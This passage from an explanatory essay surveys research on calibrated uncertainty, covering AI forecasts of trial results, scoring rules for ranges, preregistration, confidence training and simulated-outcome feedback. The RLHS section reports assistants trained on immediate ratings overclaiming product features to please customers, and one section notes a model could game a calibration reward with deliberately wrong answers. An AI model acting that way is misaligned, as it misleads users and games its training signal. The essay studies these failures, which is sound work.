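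The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' stated uncertainty was also roughly accurate. Ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75–83% of the time for five of the six models, but only 65% of the time for the oldest, GPT-5.1. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a client could have used them to tell which forecasts were less reliable.

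This is the best evidence so far that AI models can make calibrated causal claims. But an error of 0.053 is nearly as large as the average effect of 0.06 in the education trials described earlier. A school could use a forecast that accurate to rule out a very large effect, but might still not know whether a typical programme was worth paying for.

Some results might have been in the models' training data despite the cut-off dates. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and prompted the models to report any results they had been trained on. The forecasts still beat the simple benchmarks when she removed the papers with the most accurate forecasts. Selection is a more serious limitation, because she could include only results that matched a question drawn from the plans, and she favoured studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. No human experts forecast the same questions,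 so the study can't show whether the models are more accurate than experts.

The trials also had clear treatments and measurable outcomes. A chief executive deciding whether to enter a new market has no such trial to check her adviser's forecast against. At most, she can learn how well the adviser has forecast the effects of decisions that were easier to test.

### Ranges, registered plans and standard words

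Institutions can require advisers to express uncertainty even when nobody will score a particular claim for accuracy. Manski, for example, wants the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to give low and high estimates, which could be set so that the true figure has a 10% chance of being below the low one and a 10% chance of being above the high one. The CBO may already have the necessary information. In 2017 it estimated that a bill to repeal parts of Obamacare would reduce deficits by $337 billion, and said it aimed for the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes, but it didn't publish that distribution.

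Advisers who are required to give a range can still misstate their uncertainty, by making the range very wide to avoid being wrong or narrow to impress. A proper score for ranges discourages both. The usual one for an 80% range adds the range's width to ten times the distance by which the result misses it, and lower scores are again better. If a trial of coaching finds a gain of 5 points, a forecast of 0 to 20 scores 20, one of 18 to 22 scores 134, and one of −40 to +60 scores 100.

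Nobody could check a range for a law's effect on the deficit against the outcome, but the Congressional Budget Office could publish 80% ranges for the parts of its forecast that people can later check, such as how many people enrol in an insurance programme. If far fewer than 80% of those results fell inside their ranges, Congress would have reason to widen the ranges it can't check, such as those for the deficit.

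Preregistration applies earlier, when researchers choose which results to report. Researchers publicly record their main outcome and analysis before they see the data, which makes it harder to try several analyses and present the most striking one. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by a US health institute and published before 2000 had found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register such trials, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard care that new treatments were compared against, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

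A client also can't assume that a registered study will report everything its plan seems to cover. In Vivalt's study, an AI model drew 14,103 possible forecasting questions from the plans for 39 papers, but only 5,307 matched a result that the papers reported. This gap doesn't show that the researchers hid results, since they may never have meant to answer many of the model's questions.

Some institutions standardise the words they use for uncertainty. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers often took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even when they could look up the definition. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words.

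AI answers have the same problem, because different readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely an answer is to be right, looks up phrases that convey about that much confidence, and rewrites the answer to include them. It improved one measure of calibration by up to 58%. However, AI models judged how confident the phrases sounded, so human readers might respond differently. Numbers avoid much of the ambiguity of such phrases, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people are happy to accept numerical ranges.

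### Scoring a model's confidence in training

Fein and colleagues' correction stops a reward model from penalising hedges, but it doesn't teach the main model when to hedge. To teach that, the training has to compare the model's confidence with whether its answers were right.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to state its uncertainty accurately by adding the Brier score to ordinary training on questions with checkable answers. The model gives an answer and a confidence score. It gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its confidence in either case. If its answer has a 60% chance of being right and it says 60%, it earns 0.36 on average (0.60 − 0.24). If it says 90%, it earns 0.27. Ordinary training would give it 0.60 either way.

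This could have backfired, because a model can achieve perfect calibration by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The Brier version avoids this problem because an answer with a chance *p* of being right, stated with honest confidence, scores *p*² on average, so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher average score. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, would not work here, because an honest 60% answer would score about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would score zero.

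Damani and colleagues tested the method on a small open model. They asked it questions about several paragraphs of text, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after the new training. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%).

The new training helped less on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The gap there was 0.40 before any training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after the new training. A model with a gap of 0.21, which for example says 80% and is right 59% of the time, is still a poor adviser. The new training also made answers nearly three times as long, because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Without that analysis, answers were only slightly longer than usual, but the gap on familiar questions rose to 0.09.

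Developers can instead score a model so that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model does best under this rule if it answers only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 91% with a penalty of 10.

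On difficult mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer 34% of the time, and the share of right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. A penalty of 1 worked better for most purposes, since it cut wrong answers to 6.25% and kept right answers at 87.6%. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 learned never to answer.

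Telling a model about the penalty had much less effect. When Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 leading models that they could lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, the models still typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time. Those models are no longer the newest, but the result suggests that a client shouldn't rely on an instruction such as "only answer if you're sure".

Current models can give useful confidence scores when asked. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 99 trivia questions, and both models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones well. But rewording the request for a score moved 4–9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. Asking the same question again was also a weak check, because one model repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts.

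All of these methods need a known right answer. Developers could get such answers from completed trials, by asking a model to forecast each result and scoring its confidence. But there are far fewer good trials than trivia questions, and a model trained on them might still be overconfident about decisions nobody has tested, as Damani's model was on unfamiliar questions.

### Rating advice after its consequences

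If ratings mislead because people give them too early, one solution is to collect them later. Waiting years for each outcome would be impractical, and letting people act on bad advice would be unethical, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences in *RLHS*.

In the paper's main example, an AI shopping assistant knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. A customer who needs an 8K television may be delighted to hear that one of them has an 8K screen, then disappointed when it arrives without one. In ordinary RLHF, the rating comes right after the conversation. The new method simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets the requirement before asking for a rating. Whether the product meets the requirement doesn't depend on how the assistant described it, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

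Another AI model simulated the customers during training, but the researchers tested the finished assistants on 200 people. Each person's utility was −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product did meet it, utility was between 0 and 1, depending on how close they came to the lowest suitable price.

| Measure | Ratings before the outcome | Ratings after a simulated outcome |
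|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People who used the assistant with ordinary training did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing, but at first they were just as satisfied as people who used the other assistant. A company that looked only at early ratings would have missed the difference.

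The method worked because the simulation had accurate data on which televisions had 8K screens. A simulation of the coaching programme would need accurate data on the effects of coaching, which the director is still trying to find out. If the simulator had been trained on business bestsellers to predict that coaching adds 20 points, it would show raters good outcomes, and the training would reward the overclaim. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated, long-term causal relationships.

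### Putting the doubt in the right place

A well-meaning adviser can still do harm by expressing uncertainty about the wrong claims. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) illustrates this with a study of 210 people. They watched recordings of a puzzle game in which a human player described a piece and GPT-4.1, an AI model, chose one and placed it. Most participants couldn't see the piece and had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept the move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

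One group read messages that described the chosen piece precisely. A second group read the same descriptions, but the researchers, who knew the answers, had added an expression of doubt to about half of the messages about wrong moves. For a third group, they added the doubt where the AI's stated beliefs had been most uncertain.

| Move and who chose where to hedge | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with the hedge |
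|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves, chosen by the researchers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong moves, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
| Right moves, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |

The first drop is statistically significant and the second isn't. The third comes from only 13 moves, so its exact size is unreliable. People in the third group also seemed to trust wrong moves slightly more when the moves came without a hedge (62% compared with 56%), perhaps because they took the lack of doubt as a good sign.

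The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide to which of these moves were wrong. Of the moves it hedged on, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult games, and a better-calibrated model should do better. Participants also only said what they would do and did not play the game.

A consultancy that prints the same disclaimer about causation in every report has this problem too. The disclaimer may be true, but a client can't use it to work out which claims to doubt.

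Poelitz and colleagues also got people to accept fewer wrong moves without giving them an estimate of uncertainty. People accepted 78% of the wrong moves when they saw the AI's original, often vague messages. They accepted 57% when the message described exactly which piece the AI had chosen, because some of them could see that it was the wrong one. A consultant can similarly tell the director that her 20-point gain compares managers who chose to be coached with managers who didn't.
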